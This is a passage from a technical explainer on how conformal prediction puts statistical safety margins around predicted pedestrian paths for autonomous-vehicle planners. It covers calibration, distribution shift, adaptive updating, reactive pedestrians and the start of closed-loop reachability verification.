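The test data avoid most of these problems. The certificates come from recordings of pedestrians, mostly filmed from above, in which people had marked or checked the positions. The pedestrians mostly walk among other pedestrians, not in front of cars. Bahari and colleagues also ran EqMotion on histories that a real detector and tracker had extracted from driving data. In their example scenes, the original predictions changed considerably, while the smoothed ones stayed inside their boxes. The paper does not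 report how often a tracker's errors exceed 0.1 m in total.

Another limitation is that the boxes bound only how far an input error can move the prediction. The person may not follow the prediction even when the input is perfect. With clean histories, EqMotion's predicted final position was off by 1.12 m on average. If the model predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, and the box around her predicted position is 0.8 m wide, she may still step into the road. A margin that covers this error has to come from how far people have strayed from earlier predictions, as in conformal prediction.

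## How does conformal prediction put a guaranteed margin around a predicted path?

*Conformal prediction* turns a predictor's past errors into a margin that contains the true position with a probability engineers pick in advance. Research on driving mostly uses *split conformal prediction*, which sets aside part of the recorded data for measuring errors and trains the predictor on the rest.

### One new error among 199 old ones

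Suppose a predictor outputs where a pedestrian will be in 2 s. Engineers run it on 199 recorded pedestrians whose paths they did not use for training. These recordings form the *calibration set*. For each one the engineers calculate a *score*, here the distance between the predicted and the true position. They sort the scores and use one of them as the margin. With n scores and a permitted miss probability α, they take the k-th smallest, where

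k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For n = 199 and α = 0.05, k is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest score is 0.8 m, the margin is a circle with a radius of 0.8 m around the next predicted position.

The new pedestrian's score is not yet known, but if nothing sets her apart from the 199 others, it is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 200th when all 200 are sorted. It lies within the margin if it takes one of the first 190 places, which has a probability of 190/200 = 95%. The added 1 in the formula counts her. If engineers left it out and took the 189th score (95% of 199, rounded to the nearest whole number), the coverage would drop to 94.5%.

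This argument holds for any predictor, from a transformer with billions of parameters to a formula that assumes every pedestrian stands still. If most of the recorded pedestrians were walking at 1.4 m/s, the formula's margin for a prediction two seconds ahead would be about 2.8 m, and it would still contain the next pedestrian's position with probability 95%.

A valid margin can therefore be too wide to use. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports tests on vehicle paths from nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving data, with a coverage target of 90%. The predictor kept each vehicle's speed and heading constant. In one example, the vehicle turned and the margin still contained its true path, but the margin grew from about 1 m at 0.5 s to about 27 m at 6 s. That makes a circle about 54 m across, as wide as about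 15 traffic lanes.

The argument depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the 200 scores could be reordered without changing their joint probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that independent draws from the same source satisfy it. Paths from the training data break the assumption because the predictor has already adapted to them, so its errors there are unusually small. Exchangeability also fails when traffic changes or reacts to the car.

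Consecutive frames from one drive show the same street, weather and people, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand separate encounters. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) calibrates the clearance between a planned trajectory and other road users on 300 recorded drives, 100 each from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. It takes only one planning decision from each drive. Its predictor considers at most 12 road users. If it leaves out one who matters, the real clearance is smaller than the predicted one, and the difference enters the score, so the margin accounts for omissions as well as wrong predictions.

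### Twenty steps at once

A planner needs margins that hold for the whole path, and 95% coverage at each step does not guarantee 95% coverage of the path. Over 20 steps, the margin could miss a different 5% of people at each step, and then every path would contain a miss.

The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted miss probability over the steps. If each of 20 margins fails with probability at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, the probability that any of them fails is at most 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. But each margin now needs more data. With 199 paths, the rank is 200 × 0.9975 = 199.5, which rounds up to 200. There is no 200th score, so the margin is infinite. The rank stays within the calibration set only if

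n ≥ (1 − α)/α,

which is 0.9975/0.0025 = 399 paths. Even then, the margin at each step is the largest error in the whole set, so one person who broke into a run, or one mislabelled recording, can determine it.

Dividing the probability also makes the margins wider than necessary. Someone who strays from the prediction at 1.5 s usually strays at 2 s too, so misses at different times tend to occur on the same paths, but the calculation allows for the case in which they never do.

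Engineers can avoid both problems by giving each path a single score. They divide the error at each time step by a typical error for that step, then take the largest result. Without the division, the last step would nearly always set the score, because errors grow with time, and the margin half a second ahead would be as wide as the margin 2 s ahead. The table shows this calculation for one path, with invented figures.

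| Time ahead | Typical error | Error on this path | Ratio | Margin if the 190th score is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.10 m | 0.12 m | 1.2 | 0.16 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.20 m | 0.18 m | 0.9 | 0.32 m |
| 1.5 s | 0.35 m | 0.49 m | 1.4 | 0.56 m |
| 2.0 s | 0.50 m | 0.60 m | 1.2 | 0.80 m |

The path's score is its largest ratio, 1.4. If the 190th smallest of 199 such scores is 1.6, then with probability 95% the next path stays within 1.6 times the typical error at every step. Nineteen paths are enough for a finite margin, however many steps there are. Engineers must fix the typical errors before calibration, using other data. If they used the calibration paths, those paths would fit the margins better than a new path would.

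In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) choose the weights by optimisation instead of dividing by typical errors. Their score is R = max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T), where R_t is the error at step t and w_t its weight. They search for weights that sum to 1 and make the 95th percentile of R as small as possible. If C is the k-th smallest score, the margin at step t is C/w_t.

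The exact form of the search needs a yes/no variable for every step of every path, to mark the step with the largest weighted error. Cleaveland and colleagues drop these variables and require only that R be at least as large as each weighted error. They prove that this doesn't change the optimum. In their experiments, dropping the variables cut the average solving time from 0.525 s to 0.207 s.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method on simulated pedestrians, with 20 predictions covering 2.5 s. Of 646 calibration paths, they used 50 to choose the weights and the other 596 to set the margin. They repeated the experiment 100 times with different random splits. With a target of 95%, the optimised margins contained the whole path in 95.6% of cases on average. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of error equally over the 20 steps gave 99.5%, with much larger regions. On predictions of a fighter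 jet's altitude, coverage was similar (95.3% and 99.3%), but optimising the weights shrank the regions less. The researchers attribute this to the pedestrian data having more extreme errors. The divided method has to use the 99.75th percentile of the errors, which is far above the 95th when extreme errors are common.

### How a planner uses the margin

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) builds the margins into a planner. If the car has to stay 2 m away from a pedestrian and the margin for a given moment is 0.8 m, the planner keeps the car at least 2.8 m from her predicted position. If she is within 0.8 m of that position, she is at least 2 m from the car. With several pedestrians, the score is the largest error among them, so the margin holds for all of them together.

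The planner uses *model predictive control*: it plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again with new observations. Lindemann and colleagues prove that a car controlled in this way keeps its distance throughout a run with probability at least 95%. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The pedestrians walk as they would if the car weren't there.
- The calibration paths and the new paths come from the same source.
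- At every step, the planner finds a plan that satisfies all its constraints.

The guarantee depends heavily on the last assumption, that a permitted plan always exists. Because the planner replans at every step, the proof uses only the margin for the next step, which may be half a second ahead. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2 s to stop, so it may keep its distance for the next half second even when it can no longer avoid a collision. The assumption excludes this case. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee in an emergency where a pedestrian steps out so close that no permitted plan is left.

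Lindemann and colleagues tested the planner in two simulations. In one, a robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps of an eighth of a second. They divided the allowed 5% chance of a miss over the steps and calibrated on 2,000 paths. The margins contained the pedestrians' whole movement in 498 of 500 test cases, a miss rate of 0.4%. The planner was also scored with a penalty for high speeds, and so also for detours. The average penalty was 367 with replanning and 414 when the planner followed its initial plan to the end.

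The other simulation used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A car crossed an intersection with four pedestrians in 30 s runs, planning twice a second. The researchers had to depart from the theorem. A run has 60 steps, but they divided the 5% over only 30 because they had too few calibration paths. With 1,500 paths and 60 steps, the margin would have been the largest error in the set. For predictions a given time ahead, they used the smallest of the margins computed at different moments of the run. They also let the planner relax the distance constraint, because the simulated car moved differently from the planner's model and the planner would otherwise sometimes have found no plan. A planner that had to fix the whole route in advance found no plan, because the margins for distant times were too wide.

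The car broke the distance constraint in one of 100 runs, and the margins for the next step held in 99.985% of cases, above the required 99.83%. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4.7%, at 95% confidence, so the result fits the permitted 5% but doesn't establish a much lower rate. The guarantee applies only to scenes like these, which always contained four pedestrians with the same random habits.

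### Checking a rule while the car drives

Besides avoiding collisions, a car must follow rules such as "stay in the lane" or "if you drift, return within 5 s". Engineers can write these rules in temporal logic and calculate a number for how well a trajectory satisfies each one. For the rule "stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian", this number is the car's smallest distance from the pedestrian minus 2 m. It is positive if the car obeys the rule throughout and negative if the car breaks it at any point.

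*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies conformal prediction to this number. STL is signal temporal logic, which the paper uses to write the rules. The paper's direct method predicts the trajectory and calculates the number from that prediction. The score is how much the predicted number overstated the true one. Suppose the 95% margin for this overstatement is 0.8 m. If the predicted smallest distance is 3.1 m, the predicted number is 1.1 m, which exceeds the margin, so the checker reports that the car will obey the rule. If the predicted distance is 2.6 m, the number is 0.6 m and the checker cannot confirm this.

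The indirect method puts a margin around the predicted state at every step, then finds the worst value the number can take within those margins. It shows which step and which part of the rule are at risk, so it can help a planner correct the plan. But it divides the miss probability among all the steps, so it needs more data and less often confirms that the path will satisfy the rule. For a rule covering 200 steps, it needs at least 3,999 calibration paths, while the direct method needs 19.

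Lindemann and colleagues tried the direct method on two lane-keeping networks in CARLA, on a long left turn. For each network they used 700 runs to train a predictor, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. The rule required the car to stay within 2.25 m of the lane's centre from 10 s onwards. The margin held in 95 of the 100 test runs for each network. The checker wrongly gave the all-clear in one test run for one network and in none for the other. Runs in which it gave no all-clear count as correct, so these error counts do not show how useful the checker is. The same predictors could also be used, without retraining, to check a second rule, about returning to the centre after a drift.

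The 95% applies to a check at one moment fixed in advance. A car that repeated the check every half second would risk a false all-clear each time. The method also sets no limit on false alarms.

### Newer planners

The 2022 planner gives every step the same share of the permitted risk. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that can give more of the risk to the steps where it is most useful. For every place and time, it calculates a confidence level, the share of calibration paths whose error was at most the distance from that place to the nearest predicted obstacle. If a place is 1.2 m from the nearest predicted pedestrian and 970 of 1,000 calibration errors were at most 1.2 m, the confidence is 97%. The planner then searches for a route that combines short travel time with high confidence.

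The bound on the probability of a collision is the sum of the amounts by which each step's confidence falls below 100%. With 19 steps at 99.9% and one at 97%, it is 19 × 0.1% + 3% = 4.9%. A planner that required 99.75% at every step could not pass through the narrow spot, even though its total bound, 5%, is slightly higher. However, the confidence formula leaves out the new case. If all 1,000 errors are smaller than the distance, the formula gives 100%, while conformal prediction supports only 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Over 20 such steps, the formula gives a risk of zero, but the correct bound is about 2%. Liang and colleagues also describe a second planner, which adjusts its margins as new observations arrive.

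The car's own motion is uncertain as well. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, compare the path a simplified model predicts for a robot with the path the robot takes under the same commands. They enlarge every obstacle and shrink the goal area by the resulting margin. The score for each planning problem is the largest deviation over every plan that would work in the model, so the margin holds whichever of those plans the planner picks. They can't try every plan, so in practice they use a limited number.

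*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice of plan matters, using a planner that parks a vehicle from overhead images. One network predicts how an internal description of the scene will change for a given series of steering and speed commands, and another converts the result into the vehicle's motion. The margin comes from 1,000 calibration runs, each scored by its largest normalised error, with α = 0.05. At each planning step, the system tries between 160 and 640 candidate plans in several rounds. A safety check cuts each plan off at the last point from which the vehicle could still stop within the safe area, allowing for the margins.

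Kim and colleagues ran 96 parking tasks in each of three settings. The table gives the share of tasks in which the vehicle parked correctly without a violation.

| Setting | Full system | Safety check without margins | No safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 84.4% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| Tractor with trailer | 82.3% | 72.9% | 60.4% |
| Car in a photorealistic scene | 99.0% | 97.9% | 84.4% |

The full system had no collisions or other violations in 288 runs, which puts the true violation rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. Without the safety check, the tractor with trailer broke a safety limit in 34.4% of runs. Removing only the margins caused violations in the two simpler simulations. The tasks were slow manoeuvres among parked vehicles, at no more than 1.5 m/s.

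The formal guarantee covers one plan that the vehicle carries out without replanning, but the tested vehicle replanned every 0.2 s. Kim and colleagues also point out that the guarantee does not cover all the candidate plans at once. A planner that examines hundreds of plans tends to choose one that looks better than it is, partly because the prediction for it is too optimistic. The prediction error for that plan can then be larger than the errors in the calibration runs, which used recorded commands rather than plans selected this way. Conformal prediction covers the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration runs. The margins also don't account for errors in locating the obstacles, which are a matter for verifying the whole loop from sensor to brakes.

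### What the 95% is an average of

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets and new scenes, so a car that uses one particular calibration set may have higher or lower coverage. According to Lindemann and colleagues' survey, the coverage for a fixed set follows a beta distribution centred on the target. With 199 paths and α = 0.05, the true coverage usually lies between about 92% and 98%, and it is below 95% in nearly half of all calibration sets. In the nuScenes tests, ordinary split conformal prediction reached its 90% target in only 55.4% of 1,000 trials.

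Engineers can guard against an unlucky set of paths by using a larger score as the margin. To be 95% sure that the margin covers at least 95% of new pedestrians, they need the 195th smallest of the 199 scores instead of the 190th. The survey also gives a simpler formula, which replaces the percentile 1 − α with 1 − α + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)), where β is the permitted probability of an unlucky set. Here, that formula needs more than 199 paths to give a finite margin.

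However much data is used, the guarantee is still an average over scenes. Suppose the predictor expects all 1,000 recorded pedestrians at a kerb to wait, but 40 step out. The other 960 move by at most 0.3 m. More than 95% of the scores are then 0.3 m or less, so the margin is at most 0.3 m. It contains about 96% of pedestrians, which meets the 95% requirement, but misses every one who steps into the road. In the running example the pedestrian stands 1.5 m from the car's path, so a planner using this margin would drive on at 10 m/s.

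Lowering α to 1% would raise the margin to about 2.8 m after 2 s, the size of the errors for pedestrians who step out. The car would then have to slow down for everyone near a kerb. A better solution is a multimodal predictor that outputs both a waiting and a crossing path. Engineers can then use the distance from the pedestrian's actual position to the nearer path as the score, and the planner has to avoid a small circle around each. But a predictor that outputs paths in every direction would also score well, and it would leave the planner no room.

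Ideally, the margin would hold with 95% probability for this pedestrian in this scene. Lindemann and colleagues note in their survey that no method can guarantee this without assumptions, such as a limited number of possible inputs. Engineers can instead calibrate separately for groups, such as children, cyclists and wheelchair users. Each group then needs its own calibration set, with at least 19 cases for 95% coverage, and the car has to identify the group correctly. Uber's software in Tempe would have looked up the margin for a vehicle or a bicycle instead of a pedestrian. Errors can differ widely between groups. In the nuScenes tests, the 90th percentile of the error was 20.2 m when the calibration and test vehicles drove straight and 29.7 m when they turned.

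Coverage can also be worse among the plans the car carries out than among all plans. Suppose a clearance check with 95% coverage approves 200 of 1,000 plans. The guarantee permits 50 misses among the 1,000, and all 50 could fall among the 200 approved plans, which would make a quarter of them unsafe. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification* reports the share of all test drives that contain an approved but unsafe plan. That share can be low even if the check is often wrong when it approves a plan.

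### Rare failures

Most misses don't lead to a collision, but a car that drives for thousands of hours needs a miss probability far below 5%. A finite margin with a miss probability of at most α requires at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases.

| Permitted miss probability | One score per path | Divided over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 399 |
| 1% | 99 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 19,999 |
| One in ten million | 9,999,999 | 199,999,999 |

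If a car passes 100 pedestrians an hour, one miss in ten million is one in 100,000 hours. To show this with conformal prediction, engineers need about ten million separate encounters, or about 30 million for 95% confidence that one particular calibration set gives this coverage. Ten million runs of 30 seconds in a real-time simulator, like the ones Lindemann and colleagues used, would take one computer nine and a half years. Many computers can share the work, but simulated pedestrians are exchangeable with real ones only if they behave in the same way.

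With the minimum number of calibration cases, the margin is the largest error in ten million encounters. Some of those pedestrians will have sprinted or turned round, so the margin may be nearly as large as the distance a person can cover in the time the prediction spans. A planner could then use that distance as the margin instead, which requires a limit on how fast people move but no calibration data.

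## Does the margin still hold when traffic changes or reacts to the car?

A conformal margin's coverage guarantee holds only if the new encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones. This assumption fails in three common ways. Engineers may count many overlapping moments from one drive as separate cases. The car may drive in a city or season that the recordings don't cover. And other road users react to the car, so their behaviour depends partly on the margin.

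### Many moments from one drive

Suppose engineers record 20 drives and take 1,000 predictions from each. On average, one drive in ten takes place in heavy rain, when the errors are several times larger. The chance that none of the 20 drives was rainy is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In that case all 20,000 errors come from dry weather, and the margin will fail repeatedly on the next rainy drive.

The remedy is to score each drive by its largest error, just as a path can have one score for all its time steps. Only the drives then have to be exchangeable, so the moments within a drive can depend on each other in any way. The margin holds throughout a new drive with the chosen probability.

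This stronger guarantee requires a wider margin. If one prediction in 100 is wrong by more than 2 m, and these errors are spread evenly over the drives, nearly every drive of 1,000 predictions contains at least one. The whole-drive margin then has to exceed 2 m, although a margin for single predictions could be much smaller. The guarantee also assumes drives of similar length, so a margin calibrated on half-hour trips does not apply to a robotaxi's ten-hour shift, which has more chances for a large error.

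In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed calibrate on whole drives, scoring each one by how far the planner overestimated its clearance. They used 150 drives for calibration and another 150 for testing, and aimed for a margin that would hold in 90% of drives. When the planner estimated clearance from a single predicted future, the margin was 1.43 m and held in 93.3% of the test drives. With that margin subtracted from the estimated clearance, the method could certify that the car would not touch anyone in 68.7% of the plans.

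They also tried a more pessimistic estimate, the average clearance over the worst 10% of sampled futures (conditional value at risk, or CVaR). Because this estimate was already low, it needed a correction of only 0.03 m. The margin held in 96.7% of the test drives, and the method certified 87.3% of the plans. However, each drive had only one planning decision, so the experiment did not test how wide the margin becomes when each score comes from the worst of many moments.

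### A new city or season

Chang and Ahmed also calibrated separately in each of their three cities, using 50 drives for calibration and 50 for testing, again with a target of 90%.

| City | Margin, single predicted future | Coverage | Margin, worst 10% of futures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.66 m | 88% | 0.24 m | 98% |
| Pittsburgh | 0.15 m | 92% | 0.03 m | 96% |
| Singapore | 2.70 m | 94% | 0.02 m | 98% |

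With the single predicted future, the Singapore margin is 2.70 m, 18 times the Pittsburgh margin. It is the 46th smallest of 50 scores, so the planner overestimated the clearance by 2.70 m or more in at least five of the Singapore calibration drives, and the Pittsburgh margin would have failed in all of them. The experiment did not calibrate in one city and test in another, so it doesn't show how far coverage would fall. With only 50 drives per city, a few unusual ones can determine the result, and Chang and Ahmed warn against ranking the cities by difficulty.

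Coverage is an average, so when one margin is set for all three cities together, most of the misses could happen in one city, and a car that drives only there would have less than 90% coverage.

Engineers can recalibrate in the new city, but they have to collect drives there before the car has a valid margin. If they know how the mix of scenes differs, they can reweight the old recordings instead. Suppose 10% of the calibration drives were rainy and 50% of the drives in the new city will be. Each rainy drive then counts nine times as much as a dry one. This works only if people in the new city behave in the rain as they did in the old one.

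Another option is to widen the margin to allow for a shift of limited size. If the change can increase any person's prediction error by at most 0.5 m, widening a 0.8 m margin to 1.3 m keeps its coverage, because every error that was within 0.8 m is still within 1.3 m. Engineers can also set an upper bound on the share of people who behave differently. Suppose 2% of the pedestrians at a kerb step out in the old city and 5% in the new one, and nothing else differs. Coverage can then fall by at most 3 percentage points, so a margin calibrated for 98% in the old city covers at least 95% in the new one. Calibrating for 98% takes at least 49 cases, compared with 19 for 95%.

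In both versions, the limit on the shift is an added assumption, because the old recordings contain no information about how people behave in the new city. If engineers collect enough recordings there to establish the limit, they can usually calibrate on those recordings directly and don't need the limit.

### Adjusting the margin on the road

*Adaptive conformal inference* changes the margin while the car is driving and needs no limit on the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The car checks after each prediction whether the margin contained the true position. It then updates the miss probability αₜ that it uses to calculate the next margin:

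αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, eₜ is 1 if the margin missed and 0 if it held, and γ is a learning rate that engineers choose. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005. If the car calculates the margin from its last 199 errors and αₜ is 0.05, a miss moves the margin from the 190th smallest error to the 192nd.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T predictions,

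number of misses = αT + (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ)/γ,

where the last term in the bracket is the value of αₜ after the final update. This value can't fall below −γ. Once αₜ reaches 0 the margin is infinite, so it can't miss, and αₜ rises again. In the example there are therefore at most 0.05T + 6 misses. At two predictions a second, that is 66 in ten minutes, or 5.5%. The calculation uses no assumption about how people move, so it holds in a new city, in a new season and when people react to the car.

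But the guarantee limits only the total number of misses, not when they occur. A rule that used an infinite margin for 19 predictions out of 20 and no margin for the twentieth would also have a 5% miss rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

The misses can cluster when the car most needs the margin. Suppose the car drives along an empty stretch where its predictions are easy, and the margin holds 100 times in a row, which takes 50 s. αₜ rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the margin is now the 180th smallest error instead of the 190th. If a pedestrian then steps off the kerb, the car uses a smaller margin than it would have 50 s earlier. Even from αₜ = 0.05, the margin can miss five times in a row before it becomes infinite. Five misses take 2.5 s, but the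 car in the running example reaches the pedestrian in 2 s.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) builds the update rule into a planner. A prediction 2 s ahead can only be checked 2 s later, so the planner updates each margin from the latest prediction that has been checked. It replaces the infinite margin with the farthest distance the obstacle could move in one step. The theorem limits the average collision risk, but it uses only the errors of one-step predictions and assumes that the planner always finds a permitted plan.

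Dixit and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated drone that had to dodge a flying frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each setting. At a target miss rate of 5%, the planner had a permitted plan in 80.9% of the runs and avoided the frisbee in all of those. An alternative that assumed normally distributed errors had a plan in 97.6% of the runs and also avoided the frisbee in all of them, but it kept a larger distance on average. Dixit and colleagues attribute the difference to sudden jumps in the margin when the learning rate is too high. With a low rate, the margin changes smoothly but takes longer to respond to a change in behaviour. The theorem assumes that a permitted plan exists, so it does not cover the other 19.1% of runs.

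### When the pedestrian reacts to the margin

Suppose engineers calibrate on recordings of a car that passes pedestrians at 10 m/s as long as it can stay 1 m away from them. When the car approaches at that speed, 97 of 100 pedestrians wait at the kerb, and the 95% margin is 0.8 m. The engineers add this margin to the 1 m, so the planner must now keep the car 1.8 m from a pedestrian's predicted position. The pedestrian in the running example stands 1.5 m from the car's path, so the car now slows to 5 m/s instead of passing at 10 m/s.

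A pedestrian sees the car slow down, assumes it is giving way, and steps out. If 40 of 100 pedestrians do this while the predictor still predicts that they will wait, the margin fails to cover about 40% of them. These misses don't necessarily lead to collisions, since a car at 5 m/s needs only 5 m to stop. But the 95% was calculated for the car's earlier, faster driving, so it no longer applies. If the engineers recalibrate on the slower car, the margin grows to about 2.8 m, the distance a pedestrian can walk in 2 s. The car then slows even earlier, and the pedestrians' behaviour may change again.

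Dixit and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who reacts by stopping when a robot comes too close. If the predictor expected her to keep walking, its error is the distance she would have covered.

Recorded drives hide this problem. Chang and Ahmed measured the true clearance by comparing the trajectory their planner chose with the movements of people who had been reacting to the different path the recorded car drove. They also ran a version of their planner in a simulator, but that version used an uncalibrated rule, and they claim no conformal guarantee for it.

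### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Engineers can drive with the current margin, collect new errors, calculate a new margin and repeat these steps until the margin stops changing. The recorded drives and future drives then use the same margin, so they can be exchangeable again.

Whether repeated recalibration settles on a stable margin depends on how strongly people react to the car. Suppose the calibrated margin is 0.8 m when the car drives with no margin, and each metre of margin the car then uses raises the next calibrated margin by 0.5 m. Successive margins are 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 m, and they approach 1.6 m. If each metre instead raises the next margin by 1.5 m, the margins are 0.8, 2.0, 3.8 and 6.5 m, and they keep growing.

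Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, prove that the cycle converges if this factor is below 1 (a contraction). They take a weighted average of the old and new margins in each round to avoid large jumps. In their simulations, vehicles that steer like cars cross a circular area while avoiding each other. In the table, "missed" is the share of predictions for which the vehicle ended up outside the margin, and "success" is the share of runs in which the planner's vehicle reached its goal in time without a collision.

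| Method | Two vehicles: missed (target 15%) | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: missed (target 10%) | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated repeatedly | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with predictor retrained | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The margin calibrated once was far too wide with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock, with neither vehicle making progress. With three vehicles, all of which used margins, it was too narrow and failed four times as often as permitted, but only 2.3% of those runs ended in a collision.

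Repeated calibration came much closer to the target, but the version without retraining still slightly exceeded it with three vehicles. That version met the stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit ran it longer, the margins started to change again. The theorem guarantees coverage only at the point where the margins settle, so it does not apply to earlier rounds or to a cycle that drifts away from that point.

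### A margin for the next planner

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want a guarantee for every round. They calibrate on runs of the current planner, as before, but then widen the margin by the most that people's paths could change when the next planner takes over. If κ is the largest change in path, in metres, that a change of one metre in the margin can cause, the new margin has to satisfy

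r_new ≥ q + κ · |r_new − r_old|,

where q is the newly calibrated margin and r_old the one used in the last round. The new margin appears on both sides because it determines how much the car's driving will change. When the margin is shrinking, the smallest solution is (q + κ · r_old)/(1 + κ).

Suppose the car starts with a very cautious margin of 2 m, q is 0.8 m in every round, and κ is 0.25. The next margins are 1.04, 0.85 and 0.81 m. The car approaches 0.8 m in steps small enough that people's reactions to each one can't exceed the allowance. The method makes the car extra cautious in the early rounds, and it needs a starting margin already known to be safe.

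The researchers tested this on a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round and a coverage target of 90%. The pedestrian moved away when the car came near, and the predictor was designed to ignore this. With the allowance, the margin shrank to about 0.78 m and kept the required coverage. Margins calibrated only once, at about 0.54 m, contained the pedestrian's whole path in almost none of the runs. Recalibrating every round without the allowance also gave near-zero coverage at first, but coverage recovered once the margin had settled.

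The effect was much weaker in a second test, in which a quadcopter flew among five others. None of the methods led to a collision, including the one that calibrated its margins only once. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid all the aircraft around them, so they barely reacted to a change in the margin. Pedestrians fall somewhere between these two cases, but the simulations don't show where.

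The formal guarantee also applies to a plan that the car makes in advance and follows without replanning. Each round runs the same encounter 1,000 times with different random influences on the pedestrian, which is possible in a simulator but not on a street.

A similar allowance has worked for teams of cooperating robots. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested it on simulated ground robots and drones that moved in formation around obstacles, with a coverage target of 90%. Without the allowance, coverage fell below the target and fewer robots got through without a collision. Cherenson and Panagou could calculate the allowance because they had written the equations that govern the robots. For another task, with six drones carrying a load, they simulated pairs of missions that were identical except for the margin, and the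 change in error always stayed below the calculated limit.

### What a car can check while it drives

A car can check whether its margins held. If a fleet uses whole-drive margins with 95% coverage, about 5 drives in 100 should contain a miss. If 12 do, the drives are almost certainly not exchangeable with the calibration data, because chance alone would produce 12 or more less than 1% of the time. The operator can recalibrate, but only after the misses have happened. A normal count is weak evidence of safety, since a rare kind of behaviour may not have occurred yet.

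This check relies on the car's own detector and tracker. If the car never detects a person, it records no error for them. If it treats a person as a new object whenever their class changes, as Uber's software did in Tempe, it has no earlier prediction to compare with their current position. The check would therefore be least likely to record misses for the people the car perceives worst. Adaptive conformal inference has the same weakness, because its guarantee counts only the misses that the car records.

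The car can easily check what city it is in, how fast it is going and whether it is raining, so it can avoid using a margin calibrated for other conditions. It can also check at every step whether the planner has found a permitted plan. If the planner has not found one, the car needs a fallback that does not depend on the margin.

A car cannot check the limit on how strongly people react, because it would have to know how the same pedestrian would have walked if the car had driven differently. A fleet could measure the average reaction by varying its driving at random in similar scenes and comparing how people responded. But the proof requires a limit that holds for every pedestrian, including one who misreads a slowing car and runs.

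## Can the loop from sensor to brakes be verified as a whole?

The certificates and margins described so far cover one component at a time. Whether the car hits someone depends on the closed loop, in which the car senses, decides and moves, and its movement changes what it senses next. Errors can add up or cancel out over many rounds of the loop, so a network's quality alone doesn't determine whether the car is safe.

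Suppose the pedestrian is already in the car's path. The planner commands braking when the estimated distance reaches 17 m, and the car then brakes until it stops. A detector can be robust, meaning that no small change to the image alters its estimate, and still always report a distance 3 m too long. With this detector, the planner commands braking at a true distance of 14 m. The car rolls 5 m before the brakes come on, brakes over the remaining 9 m and hits the pedestrian at 3.2 m/s.

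Now suppose the planner brakes at an estimated 20 m and the detector finds her in only one of every five images. At ten images a second, the car moves 1 m between images, so it takes five images as the true distance falls from 20 m to 15 m. The detector finds her in one of the five, and the car stops in time. The car is safe in this scene even though a test on single images would give the detector a miss rate of 80%.

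Steering errors behave in the same way. If a car travelling at 10 m/s steers only by a heading estimate that is wrong by 1°, it drifts sideways by 0.17 m every second, or 1.7 m in ten seconds. If the steering also uses the car's position in the lane, it corrects the drift, and the car settles slightly to one side of the centre.

### Following every possible car at once

*Reachability analysis* tries to prove that no collision can occur within a given time. The verifier starts from a set of states, such as all those with a distance of 20 to 21 m and a speed of 9.8 to 10.2 m/s. It calculates bounds on the sensor readings, the network's output and the car's motion until the next decision. These bounds give a *reachable set*, which contains every state the car could be in at that moment. The verifier repeats the calculation for each decision. If none of the sets contains a collision, the car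 can't collide within the time covered.

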